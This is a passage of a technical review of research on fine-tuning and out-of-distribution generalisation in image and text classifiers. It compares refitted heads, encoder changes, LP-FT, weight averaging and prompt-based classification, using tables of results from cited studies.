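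A head gap can also appear when no representation has moved. In another invented example, the representation is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for negative reviews and at 1 for positive ones. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is 0, which gives 84 percent accuracy. If nine in ten reviews in the new domain are positive and the bell curves stay the same, the old threshold still gives 84 percent, but a target-fitted head moves it to about −1.1 and gets 93 percent. That nine-point gain comes only from the change in class proportions, so a fair test has to keep the proportions the same across domains or correct for them.

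### Image classifiers on a domain they had not trained on

Rosenfeld and colleagues used DomainBed, a collection of image datasets, each containing several domains with the same classes. One dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all domains but one, then froze its encoder and fitted a single new linear head to images from every domain, including the one left out. They tested this head on other images from the left-out domain. For comparison, they trained a whole network, encoder included, on every domain.

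The new head beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the network trained on every domain and sometimes did better, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. The encoder had never trained on the left-out domain, but a linear head could still use its representations to tell the classes there apart.

These results are also evidence against the inconsistent-encoder account. In a benchmark with four domains, the three training domains usually supply most of the examples for the new head. If no single head could work well on all four domains, the new head would tend to fit the training domains, and accuracy on the left-out domain would stay low.

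Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether a linear head could succeed on almost any encoder just because it had 2,048 features to draw on. They fitted the same kind of head to the pretrained encoder, and it did not reliably perform well. So fine-tuning on the other domains had made the classes easier to recover in the unseen one, and the encoder loss was negative, as in run A. When they substantially reduced the number of dimensions, the new head's advantage over ordinary training shrank but did not disappear.

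Another measurement by Rosenfeld and colleagues gives some support to the inconsistent-encoder account. They fitted a separate head to each domain and computed the cosine similarity between these heads, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The averages were 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS and 0.59 to 0.69 on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, they were only 0.20 to 0.44. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite this weak alignment to explain why a single head for all domains tends to perform poorly.

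That reading fits poorly with their main result. Low cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the domains need different heads. Two heads can point in quite different directions and still make the same predictions, if they differ mostly along directions in which the representations vary little.

Part of the disagreement arose because moving to another domain shifted and stretched the representations, which can be corrected without labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues whitened each domain's representations by subtracting the domain's mean and rescaling so that the variance was 1 in every direction and different directions were uncorrelated. This raised the cosines to between 0.59 and 0.72 on VLCS and to about 0.90 on PACS. Their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression, fits one head to the whitened training domains and whitens new inputs with an average of the training domains' corrections. On frozen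 encoders, it matched or beat the other methods they tried.

### Refitting BERT's head on MNLI and CivilComments

For text classifiers, the clearest results concern groups of examples on which a shortcut fails. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned BERT on two datasets with such groups and then replaced its head. One was MNLI, where hypotheses with words such as "no" and "never" are mostly contradictions. Its six groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of such words. The other was CivilComments, a set of online comments that annotators labelled as toxic or not. Toxic comments more often mention, for example, a religion, a gender or a race, and the groups depend on whether a comment does so.

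*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the MNLI training set with 206,175 pairs. The hypothesis contains a negation word in 14,671 of them, and 76 percent of those are contradictions. Only 1,521 of the pairs with a negation word are entailments, less than 1 percent of the whole training set. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

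Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new head to held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. Izmailov and colleagues counted only 613 held-out pairs in the smallest MNLI group, so a balanced set contains 3,678 pairs. A head with 2,304 weights could easily overfit so few examples. To limit this, Kirichenko and colleagues added an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many of them to exactly zero. They also averaged the heads fitted to ten random balanced subsets.

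Izmailov and colleagues ran the same procedure with their own fine-tuned models, using a coarser version of CivilComments with 4 groups instead of 16.

| BERT experiment | Worst group, source head | Worst group, new head | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9 | 74.7 | 8.8 |
| MNLI, Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5 | 72.6 | 5.1 |
| CivilComments, 16 groups, Kirichenko and colleagues | 55.6 | 70.1 | 14.5 |
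| CivilComments, 4 groups, Izmailov and colleagues | 61.0 | 78.8 | 17.8 |

The new head helped in every case. The two teams' gains on MNLI differ by almost four points, even though both used the same groups and the same kind of refit. Repeated runs within each team varied by about one point at most, so the size of a head gap evidently depends on details of how developers fine-tuned the encoder or fitted the new head.

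Part of the gain came from trading away accuracy on the common groups. In-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its frequency in the training set, fell from 82.8 to 82.1 percent on MNLI and from 92.1 to 87.2 percent on CivilComments. The drop on MNLI is small compared with the 8.8-point gain in the worst group. On CivilComments, the new head corrected errors on rare kinds of comment partly by making more errors on common kinds.

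The balanced data include every group, so the new head serves as a head fitted to both domains. Its results show that one boundary can achieve more even accuracy across the groups than the source head did, which is consistent with the shortcut account. The training data contained counterexamples to the negation rule, but too few to outweigh it. The experiment provides weaker evidence about new domains, because every group occurs in the training set and the test examples may all lie in regions that the training data covered.

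### Does robust training improve the encoder or the head?

Izmailov and colleagues used the refit to examine group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to lower the loss of its worst group. On MNLI, group DRO with early stopping reached 73.5 percent accuracy in the worst group, 6.0 points above ordinary training. Replacing only the head of the ordinary model recovered 5.1 of those points. Replacing the head of the group DRO model did not help on MNLI (73.3 percent), and on CivilComments it lowered accuracy from 80.4 to 77.3 percent. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mostly because it learns a better head, and that its encoder represents the class no better than an ordinary one.

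Izmailov and colleagues found a similar pattern on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images in 62 classes that Kumar and colleagues also used. The change of domain is real here, because the training images date from before 2016 and the test images are more recent. With an ordinary ResNet-50, refitting the head on recent images raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4 to 41.6 percent. With group DRO, accuracy rose from 33.1 to 42.5 percent, a gain that Izmailov and colleagues attribute to the change of date. Both encoders had a head gap of about ten points, but the refitted classifiers still got more than half of the worst region's images wrong, so the head was not the only source of error.

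Their results also give the encoder loss for Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds over water, so the background is a shortcut. A new head on the pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2 percent accuracy in the worst group, and one on the fine-tuned encoder reached 92.9 percent, so the encoder loss was −4.7 points. For ConvNeXt, a larger network trained on many more images, the worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 94.0 to 94.3 percent. On their other image datasets, fine-tuning improved the refitted head's accuracy for every model, and they report similar results for text models on MNLI.

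Replacing the head does not always restore accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half, and trained a small network on them without pretraining. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the network got 0 percent right on its worst group, and a new head could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. When the bottom half held a second digit or an item of clothing instead, the network again scored 0 percent, but a new head recovered the right answer. An encoder can apparently lose a hard-to-learn feature if an easier one always predicts the label.

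The head explains only part of ImageNet classifiers' known preference for texture over shape. On images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, a standard ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its head on images with artificially altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0 percent. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4 percent.

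### CLIP encoders get worse as fine-tuning proceeds

Fine-tuning can also harm the encoder. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* reports experiments with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which before fine-tuning can classify images without a trained head by comparing each image with text descriptions of the classes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.33 to 81.47 percent but lowered average accuracy on five related test sets from 58.32 to 53.83 percent.

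| Test set | CLIP before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (near replica) | 62.00 | 70.89 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26 | 45.83 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 53.77 | 50.18 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 77.62 | 65.34 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 49.96 | 36.92 |

These figures alone don't show which part is at fault, since fine-tuning changed both the encoder and the head. The paper therefore refitted the head on DomainNet, with real photographs for training and sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and quick drawings as new domains. It saved the encoder at several points during fine-tuning and fitted a new head to each saved encoder, using labelled examples from the new domain. On sketches, the accuracy of these new heads fell as fine-tuning went on. A poor head trained on photographs cannot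 cause this fall, because each saved encoder was tested with a new head fitted to sketches.

As the paper argues, this is evidence against the strong view that only the head is at fault. It doesn't contradict the head gaps that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. A falling curve for target-fitted heads means the encoder loss is positive, and a classifier can have both a positive encoder loss and a large head gap, as run C did.

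The encoder loss differs in sign between the two studies, probably because their pretrained encoders differed. Rosenfeld and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 whose pretrained features worked poorly on their domains, so fine-tuning had much room to improve them. CLIP classified 65.69 percent of the sketches correctly before fine-tuning, while the fully fine-tuned classifier got only 58.12 percent right. Kumar and colleagues also found their largest OOD losses with CLIP encoders.

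A simple remedy recovers more than fine-tuning took away. *Feature Protection* averages the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta$, a method known as WiSE-FT:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

| Share of fine-tuned weights, $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of the five OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 68.33 | 58.32 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
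| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.47 | 53.83 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the averaged model scores almost 10 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the new test sets and loses only 1 point on ImageNet. At 0.6, it beats both of the models it averages on both measures. A penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the pretrained model's did about as well, with 82.45 percent on ImageNet and 62.24 percent on the others. But averaging combines the heads as well as the encoders, so we can't tell from these results how much of the recovery came from repairing each.

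### Earlier layers

The heads discussed so far all take the encoder's final output as input. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) instead fitted linear heads to the outputs of earlier layers in frozen image networks. They trained some heads with labels from the new distribution and others with labels from the training distribution alone.

On Waterbirds, with plenty of labels from the new distribution, a head on the last layer of a ResNet-50 reached 93.9 percent accuracy in the worst group, and a head on the layer before it reached 94.0 percent. With training labels only, the heads reached 79.4 and 86.7 percent. Both layers contained the bird's class equally well, but the training data led to a worse boundary in the last layer. This is the clearest sign among these experiments that a representation can contain the class and still make the right head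 hard to find.

The advantage was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the classifier has to recognise blond hair and few blond people are men. With training labels only, worst-group accuracy was 56.0 percent for the last layer and 82.0 percent for the best earlier layer. Uselis and Oh still used labelled examples from the new distribution to choose the layer.

Uselis and Oh found that refitting the last layer, even on the original training set, improved worst-group accuracy over the source head on all three datasets of this kind that they tried. They don't explain the effect. It seems to support the free-head account, since the same data and encoder led to heads that behave differently on rare groups. But they tuned the refit's settings on the new distribution, which may account for some of the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on the training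 set works much less well than refitting on held-out data. One plausible reason is that the encoder has already separated the training examples so well that they no longer show which features are reliable.

To explain why earlier layers do better, Uselis and Oh compared distances within a group, such as blond men. For each layer, they computed

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{\text{mean squared distance from training to test examples}}{\text{mean squared distance among training examples}}\,\right|.$$

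A score of 0 means that test examples are as far from the training examples as the training examples are from one another. For rare groups, the score was much higher in the last layer than in earlier ones. The training and test photographs show the same kind of people, so the most likely cause is that the network memorised its few training examples from the group and moved them away from where it places new ones. Uselis and Oh also suggest memorisation as a reason for the last layer's weakness.

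Earlier layers gave almost no benefit when the style of the images changed. With training labels only, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 0.34 points on ImageNet-R and 0.91 on ImageNet-A. Vision transformers also gained less than convolutional networks. With many new labels, a ResNet gained 16.8 points on coloured digits, where colour is a shortcut. On the three datasets used to test vision transformers, their largest gain was 1.3 points.

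The earlier layer's advantage also depended on the amount of labelled data. On a version of CelebA with several shortcuts, an earlier layer beat the last layer by 6.3 points when the heads were trained on all the available labels from the new distribution, and by 27 points when they were trained on 3 percent of those labels or less. A researcher with few labels could therefore measure a small head gap on the last layer and wrongly conclude that the encoder had lost the information about the class.

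### A fine-tuned head on the pretrained encoder

O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, made the opposite swap by putting the head from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the pretrained encoder without refitting. All test inputs came from the same source as the training data.

| Task | Chance | Fine-tuned head, pretrained encoder | New linear head, pretrained encoder | Fully fine-tuned |
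|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference, 3 classes) | 33.3 | 33.7 | 71.2 | 88.7 |
| BLiMP (grammatical phenomena, 67 classes) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 66.3 | 83.0 |
| Banking77 (requests to a bank, 77 classes) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 64.3 | 92.0 |

The fine-tuned head was useless on the encoder as it was before fine-tuning, although a new head did fairly well there. Fine-tuning the encoder and head together had moved the representations so far that the head fitted only their new positions. This is the second step of the explanation given at the start.

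The swap also limits the third step, because the source head would classify inputs from a new domain at about chance level if they kept their pretrained representations while those of the training inputs moved. If a RoBERTa classifier still gets most new-domain inputs right, fine-tuning must have moved many of their representations along with those of the training inputs. Any mismatch between the head and the representations is then partial, which is consistent with the overlap Chen and colleagues found between familiar and new-domain texts.

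CLIP's vision transformer changed less drastically. With the fine-tuned head, the pretrained encoder scored far above chance, from 24.3 percent on house numbers to 73.6 percent on satellite scenes. On SUN397, which has 397 scene classes, it scored 65.3 percent, not far below the fully fine-tuned model's 74.5 percent. Results about how well CLIP's head and encoder stay matched may therefore not apply to RoBERTa.

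O'Brien and colleagues then used least squares on the training data to fit a matrix $M$ that maps the pretrained encoder's output $h$ at some layer to the fine-tuned encoder's final output. They applied the fine-tuned head $V$ to $Mh$, so the class scores are $VMh$. Since $VM$ is itself a matrix, this is equivalent to a linear head on that layer of the pretrained encoder, though fitted differently from an ordinary new head. It reached 76.3 percent accuracy on SNLI and 83.2 percent on Banking77, better on both datasets than the ordinary new head on the final layer.

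Its result on HANS is relevant to the example of the doctor and the lawyer. When training and test examples both came from HANS, an ordinary linear head on the pretrained encoder's last layer got 81.3 percent right, while the best matrix got 96.8 percent. The encoder therefore represented much of what HANS requires before any fine-tuning, and refitting a head on the last layer alone would have underestimated how much. However, a head trained on examples from HANS's templates can score well by learning their quirks, without learning a rule that would hold for other sentences.

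## Whether the head's starting weights decide the outcome

When O'Brien and colleagues moved the RoBERTa head to the pretrained encoder, it was useless because it fitted only the encoder it was trained with. Kumar and colleagues attribute the poor fit outside the training dataset to the head's random starting weights. They argue that these weights cause training to shift the encoder's representations of training inputs out of alignment with those of other inputs. If they are right, different starting weights should change accuracy on new domains. Researchers have tried new random weights, heads trained in advance, and classifiers that need no new head.

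### One hundred BERTs from the same encoder

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI pairs, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two models agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels on average. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526.

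On HANS, the same models differed greatly on some kinds of sentence and very little on others. In the examples below, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong.

| Kind of HANS pair | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped (the doctor and the lawyer) | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
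| Noun taken from a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Clause taken from after "unless" | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Passive premise, active hypothesis with the roles reversed | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One half of an "or" sentence | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows fit the shortcut account, since the same errors came back in all 100 runs. The first three fit the free-head account better, because training on MNLI did not determine how the classifier would treat these sentences and much of the outcome depended on chance. Most runs still leaned towards the word-overlap rule, with a mean accuracy of 19 percent on swapped subjects and objects, where guessing would give 50. A single dataset can apparently determine the boundary for one construction and leave it open for another.

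Sampling error cannot explain the differences. With a mean of 19 percent and 1,000 pairs of each kind, it would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but the observed standard deviation is 17 points. The range does exaggerate how far apart the boundaries are. All the pairs of one kind share a sentence pattern, so the encoder probably gives them similar representations, and a modest difference in class scores could flip hundreds of answers.

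McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that suit BERT equally well, and that the starting weights and the data order determine, essentially arbitrarily, which one training reaches. Their experiment does not show which of the two matters, because they changed both in every run.

### Separating the sources of chance

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the model's starting weights and the order of its training data separately, using five seeds for the weights and three for the order. Both affected OOD accuracy to about the same extent, though neither affected in-distribution accuracy. Changing just one often moved OOD accuracy by at least 10 percent, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. This makes it unsafe to attribute the spread among the hundred BERTs to their heads. However, the comparison doesn't separate the head from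 the encoder, so it gives no figure for the head alone.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tunes a single pretrained BERT on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, in three groups of runs. The first group varies the random initialisation, the second the order of the data, and the third the portion of the data that each model trains on. Since every run starts from the same encoder, the first group isolates the effect of the new output layer's starting weights. The paper then compares the models' accuracy, and how often they agree, in and out of distribution. Applying the same design to MNLI and HANS would show whether the head's starting weights decide the outcome, which can't be determined from the hundred BERTs.

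Pretraining also involves chance, but the hundred BERTs all started from the same pretrained encoder, so they don't show how much results vary with pretraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT encoders that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. They point out that D'Amour and colleagues had found substantial differences between such encoders on several stress tests, including HANS. The spread on HANS might be even wider if each of the hundred classifiers had its own pretrained encoder, and McCoy and colleagues expected that it would be.

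Sellam and colleagues also propose a way to judge whether a change to fine-tuning works in general or only for a particular encoder. A researcher applies the old and new procedures to each of the 25 encoders and computes the average difference in accuracy. They then repeatedly resample the encoders and test examples with replacement, recomputing the average each time. The spread of these averages indicates how uncertain the original estimate is. The tests of prepared heads in language models described below used only one pretrained RoBERTa, so their results were not checked across encoders in this way.

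### Two groups of models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives a clue to what kind of difference chance produced. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ contain all the weights of two fine-tuned models. The mixtures

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

form a straight line from one model to the other. If the loss stays low all along the line, the two models lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, they lie in different ones. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, summarise the result: sorting the hundred BERTs by basin gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on HANS's word-overlap pairs.

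Heads alone could not produce separate basins. With a frozen encoder, the cross-entropy loss $L$ is a convex function of the head's weights, which means that

$$L\big((1-\alpha)W_1+\alpha W_2\big) \le (1-\alpha)\,L(W_1)+\alpha\,L(W_2).$$

The loss of a mixture of two heads is therefore never higher than that of the worse head. If the hundred BERTs had nearly identical encoders and differed only in parts of the head that MNLI left free, the loss would not rise between any two of them. But the models fall into two basins with higher loss between them, so their encoders must differ as well. Differences in the head alone do not explain this best-known case of arbitrary OOD behaviour.

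### Joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another

Brown and colleagues located the difference more precisely by model stitching, which runs an input through the first few layers of one network $f$ and passes the result to the remaining layers of another network $g$. A small trained layer usually translates between the two, but they left it out because models fine-tuned from the same encoder seem to keep the same coordinates.

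They took the ten BERTs that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another in 190 pairings, and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining two models from the same group barely lowered accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining models from different groups also barely lowered it as long as the lower model supplied no more than about 75 percent of the layers, or nine of BERT's twelve. Beyond that point, accuracy fell significantly.

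The drop shows that the groups differ in their last few encoder layers as well as their heads, because otherwise their encoders would have been interchangeable at every depth. It also shows that the upper part of one model does not work properly with the output of the other's lower part. Yet the intact models do equally well on MNLI. Joint fine-tuning evidently reached more than one combination of late layers and head that fits the training data, and these combinations give different answers on HANS.

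The starting head could still be the cause. A random head could push the late layers toward one arrangement or the other during fine-tuning, but so could the first few hundred training examples. The ten models in each group started with unrelated random heads, yet their layers were still interchangeable, so the random start did not give each model its own incompatible representations in the layers that Brown and colleagues joined. At most, it helped determine which of two broad outcomes each model reached. They compared only the ten best and ten worst models, so the eighty in between may not divide as clearly into two groups, and even the best models got no more than 55 percent of these pairs right.

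A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares representations without asking whether another network can use them. For the same set of inputs, let $C_{fg}$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $f$'s output at some layer and those of $g$'s. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|C_{fg}\|_F^2}{\|C_{ff}\|_F\,\|C_{gg}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Identical representations score 1, and rotating one of them does not change the score. Brown and colleagues report that the two groups separate on this measure in the same late layers. Their text gives the CKA between groups as higher than within them, which by their own definition would make members of different groups more alike. That is presumably a slip, since they present both measures as telling the same story.

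Both measures used only MNLI data, so a developer could apply them without a test set from the new domain. They do not show which layers produce the errors on HANS. A more direct experiment would test the stitched models on HANS pairs and check whether their answers follow the model that supplied the lower layers or the one that supplied the upper layers.

### What a prepared head changes in RoBERTa

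In Kumar and colleagues' image classifiers, LP-FT raised out-of-distribution accuracy by almost ten points on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) studies the method in RoBERTa-base and extends the theory beyond linear encoders.

They approximate fine-tuning by a single small step of gradient descent. Let $W_0$ be the starting head, $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of the representation $h(x)$ with respect to the encoder's weights, and $\Theta(x,x_i) = J(x)J(x_i)^\top$. This last matrix, called the neural tangent kernel of the encoder, describes how an update computed on training example $x_i$ affects the representation of another input $x$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the representation of $x$ by

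$$\Delta h(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,W_0^\top (y_i-p_i)$$

and its class scores by

$$\Delta s(x) = \eta \sum_i \Big[(h(x)\cdot h(x_i)+1)\,I + W_0\,\Theta(x,x_i)\,W_0^\top\Big](y_i-p_i).$$

The first term in the brackets comes from updating the head and the second from updating the encoder. In a linear encoder, $\Theta(x,x_i)$ is the number $x\cdot x_i$ times the identity matrix, so an input at right angles to every training input keeps its representation, as in Kumar and colleagues' proof. The representations of other inputs move along the rows of the starting head. In a transformer, $\Theta$ is more complicated, and the representation of an unfamiliar input can move a long way.

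A probed head reduces the change in the representations for two reasons. It already fits the training data better, so the errors $y_i - p_i$ are smaller. It also has larger weights. $W_0$ occurs once in the change to the representation but twice in the encoder's contribution to the scores, so if the head's weights are ten times as large, the encoder can produce the same change in the scores by moving the representation a tenth as far.

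A random RoBERTa head for three classes had a total length of 0.95, close to the 0.96 expected from 2,304 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. After linear probing on Amazon reviews, the length was about 120. One likely reason for the increase is that the pretrained representations point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so a linear head needs large weights to tell them apart.

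After ordinary fine-tuning on the same reviews, the head's length was still 0.95. The head could have changed direction without changing length, but Tomihari and Sato also plotted its rows on CB, a dataset of inference problems, and found that they had barely moved, while the representations had separated by class. The encoder had adapted to a random head, which is the first half of what Kumar and colleagues claim.

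But CB has only 225 training examples. Ten passes in batches of 16 take about 150 steps. In that time, Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005 can move a weight by roughly 0.0075, less than half its typical starting size. An MNLI run takes 36,800 steps, so the head's weights can move much farther and may not stay near their starting values in models such as the hundred BERTs.

### Smaller movements, little gain in new domains

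Tomihari and Sato measured accuracy in new domains by training on 3,000 Amazon reviews with three sentiment labels and testing on three other sentiment datasets, DynaSent, SemEval and SST-5. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to some of them. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, so it can change the original matrix only in a few directions. The table averages their results over the three new datasets.

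| Method | Accuracy on Amazon | Average accuracy on the new datasets | Average distance that new-domain representations moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.04 | 49.85 | 0 |
| Joint fine-tuning, random head | 88.66 | 56.35 | 17.7 |
| LP-FT | 88.89 | 57.05 | 2.2 |
| LoRA, random head | 86.05 | 58.29 | 7.7 |
| LoRA, probed head | 88.17 | 54.84 | 2.2 |

LP-FT moved the representations of new-domain texts about an eighth as far as ordinary fine-tuning and was only 0.7 points more accurate on those texts. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.1 points on DynaSent and 1.3 on SST-5, but did slightly worse on SemEval. On each dataset, repeated runs of either method varied by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, but these figures support that only weakly.

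The LoRA results are stronger evidence against the importance of the head's starting weights. LoRA with a random head had the best average accuracy on the new datasets, and training the head first by linear probing lowered LoRA's accuracy on all three, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. LP-FT and LoRA with a probed head moved the new-domain representations equally far, but their average accuracies differ by more than two points. Distance moved is evidently a poor guide to accuracy in a new domain, as Kumar and colleagues' measurements on images had already suggested.

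The distances also make it hard to maintain, for RoBERTa, that new-domain inputs stay behind while the training inputs move away, as the feature-distortion account requires. Under ordinary fine-tuning, texts from the new datasets moved 87 to 95 percent as far as Amazon reviews. Under LP-FT, DynaSent texts moved 12 percent farther than Amazon reviews.

LP-FT also did not reliably keep the classes better separated. Tomihari and Sato measured separation with Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between class means with the spread within classes. They write that the ratio was higher for LP-FT in the new domains, but in their figures it was higher only on DynaSent (2.20 compared with 2.03). It was lower on SemEval (1.45 compared with 1.49) and SST-5 (20.2 compared with 22.6).

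The representations may have moved less on the Amazon task partly because LP-FT used a learning rate ten times lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. On RTE, another small inference dataset, both methods used the same learning rate, and LP-FT still moved the representations less than a sixth as far (3.3 compared with 21.2). A probed head therefore does limit changes to the encoder, but it is unclear whether this is due to the head's direction or its size. When Tomihari and Sato multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the representations, whether the heads were random or probed. Where LP-FT helps, it may do so because a large head limits changes to the encoder, in which case a lower learning rate or a penalty on those changes could work as well.

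LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution on five of eight standard language tasks, lost on two and tied on one. The gain was 3.2 points on CB and 2.0 on RTE, but only 0.3 on BoolQ, a larger question-answering dataset.

The larger head can also make a classifier overconfident. On BoolQ, the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy was 18.9 points after LP-FT and 13.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a single number fitted to held-out examples, reduced the gaps to 2.4 and 1.8. This is equivalent to shrinking the head after training. It leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does not move the decision boundary.

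### How long to train the head first

If a random head distorts the encoder and a fully trained one leaves it almost unchanged, a partly trained head might do better than either. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* by training the head alone for different numbers of epochs before fine-tuning the whole network.

Their theory uses the same training errors as Tomihari and Sato's. They call the average length of $y_i - p_i$ at the start of fine-tuning the average initial energy, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it limits how far the representations move:

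$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}\| \le c\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|y_i - p_i\|.$$

In a two-class problem, a random head that gives each class a probability of 0.5 has an energy of 0.71. If the probed head gives the correct class 0.9, the energy is 0.14, and the bound on the encoder's movement is a fifth as large. Ren and colleagues describe this bound as loose. A random head's weights also change direction early in fine-tuning, which pulls the encoder first one way and then another, and the bound leaves out this effect.

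Most of their experiments used a ResNet-50 and photographs. The results depended on how well the pretrained features suited the new task.

| Pretraining → task | No head training | 200 epochs of head training | Best length, chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels → flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet with labels → flowers | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
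| ImageNet with labels → STL-10 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

Across the ten reported combinations of pretraining and task, 200 epochs of head training gave better results than none in four cases and worse in six. The largest loss was 16.7 points, for an encoder pretrained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned to recognise flowers. That encoder had to change a great deal, and the long-trained head limited that change. The best intermediate length did better than both extremes in all ten cases, but it was chosen on validation data, which gives it an advantage over two fixed lengths.

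Starting with more random weights can even help. When Ren and colleagues discarded the pretrained weights in the last blocks of a ResNet-50, treated those blocks as part of the head and trained them first, accuracy on quick drawings rose from 59.7 to 68.1 percent. The later pretrained layers were presumably too specialized for photographs. This result fits the view that an encoder's features are worth protecting only if they suit the task, rather than a general rule that random weights damage a classifier.

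Ren and colleagues also swapped heads among small networks trained on handwritten digits, varying how long each head was trained before fine-tuning. Encoders that started with random or barely trained heads worked badly with heads from other runs. With longer head training, the heads became almost interchangeable. A random start therefore makes an encoder and its head more specific to each other, at least in these networks.

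None of this establishes an effect on new domains, since each task's test examples came from the same source as its training data. The length of head training also affects how much the encoder changes. A gain from choosing that length well does not show that the head's starting direction caused the gain, because other ways of limiting changes to the encoder might have had the same benefit.

### Keeping the word-prediction layer

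A language model that learned to fill in missing words already has an output layer that scores every word in its vocabulary. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, used this layer instead of a new head. They added a phrase such as "This movie is" and a blank to each review, and let words such as "great" stand for the positive class. The classifier predicted the class whose word scored highest in the blank. Fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, as usual.

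They compared the method with a standard new head and with LP-FT, using RoBERTa and five datasets of positive and negative reviews. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from one dataset and tested it on all five. Their reported averages include the tests on each model's own training dataset. Separating these from the other twenty combinations of training and test datasets gives a clearer comparison.

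| Method | Same dataset (%) | Other datasets (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head | 91.3 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| LP-FT | 91.8 | 87.4 | 4.4 |
| Prompt and word-prediction layer | 91.6 | 89.2 | 2.4 |

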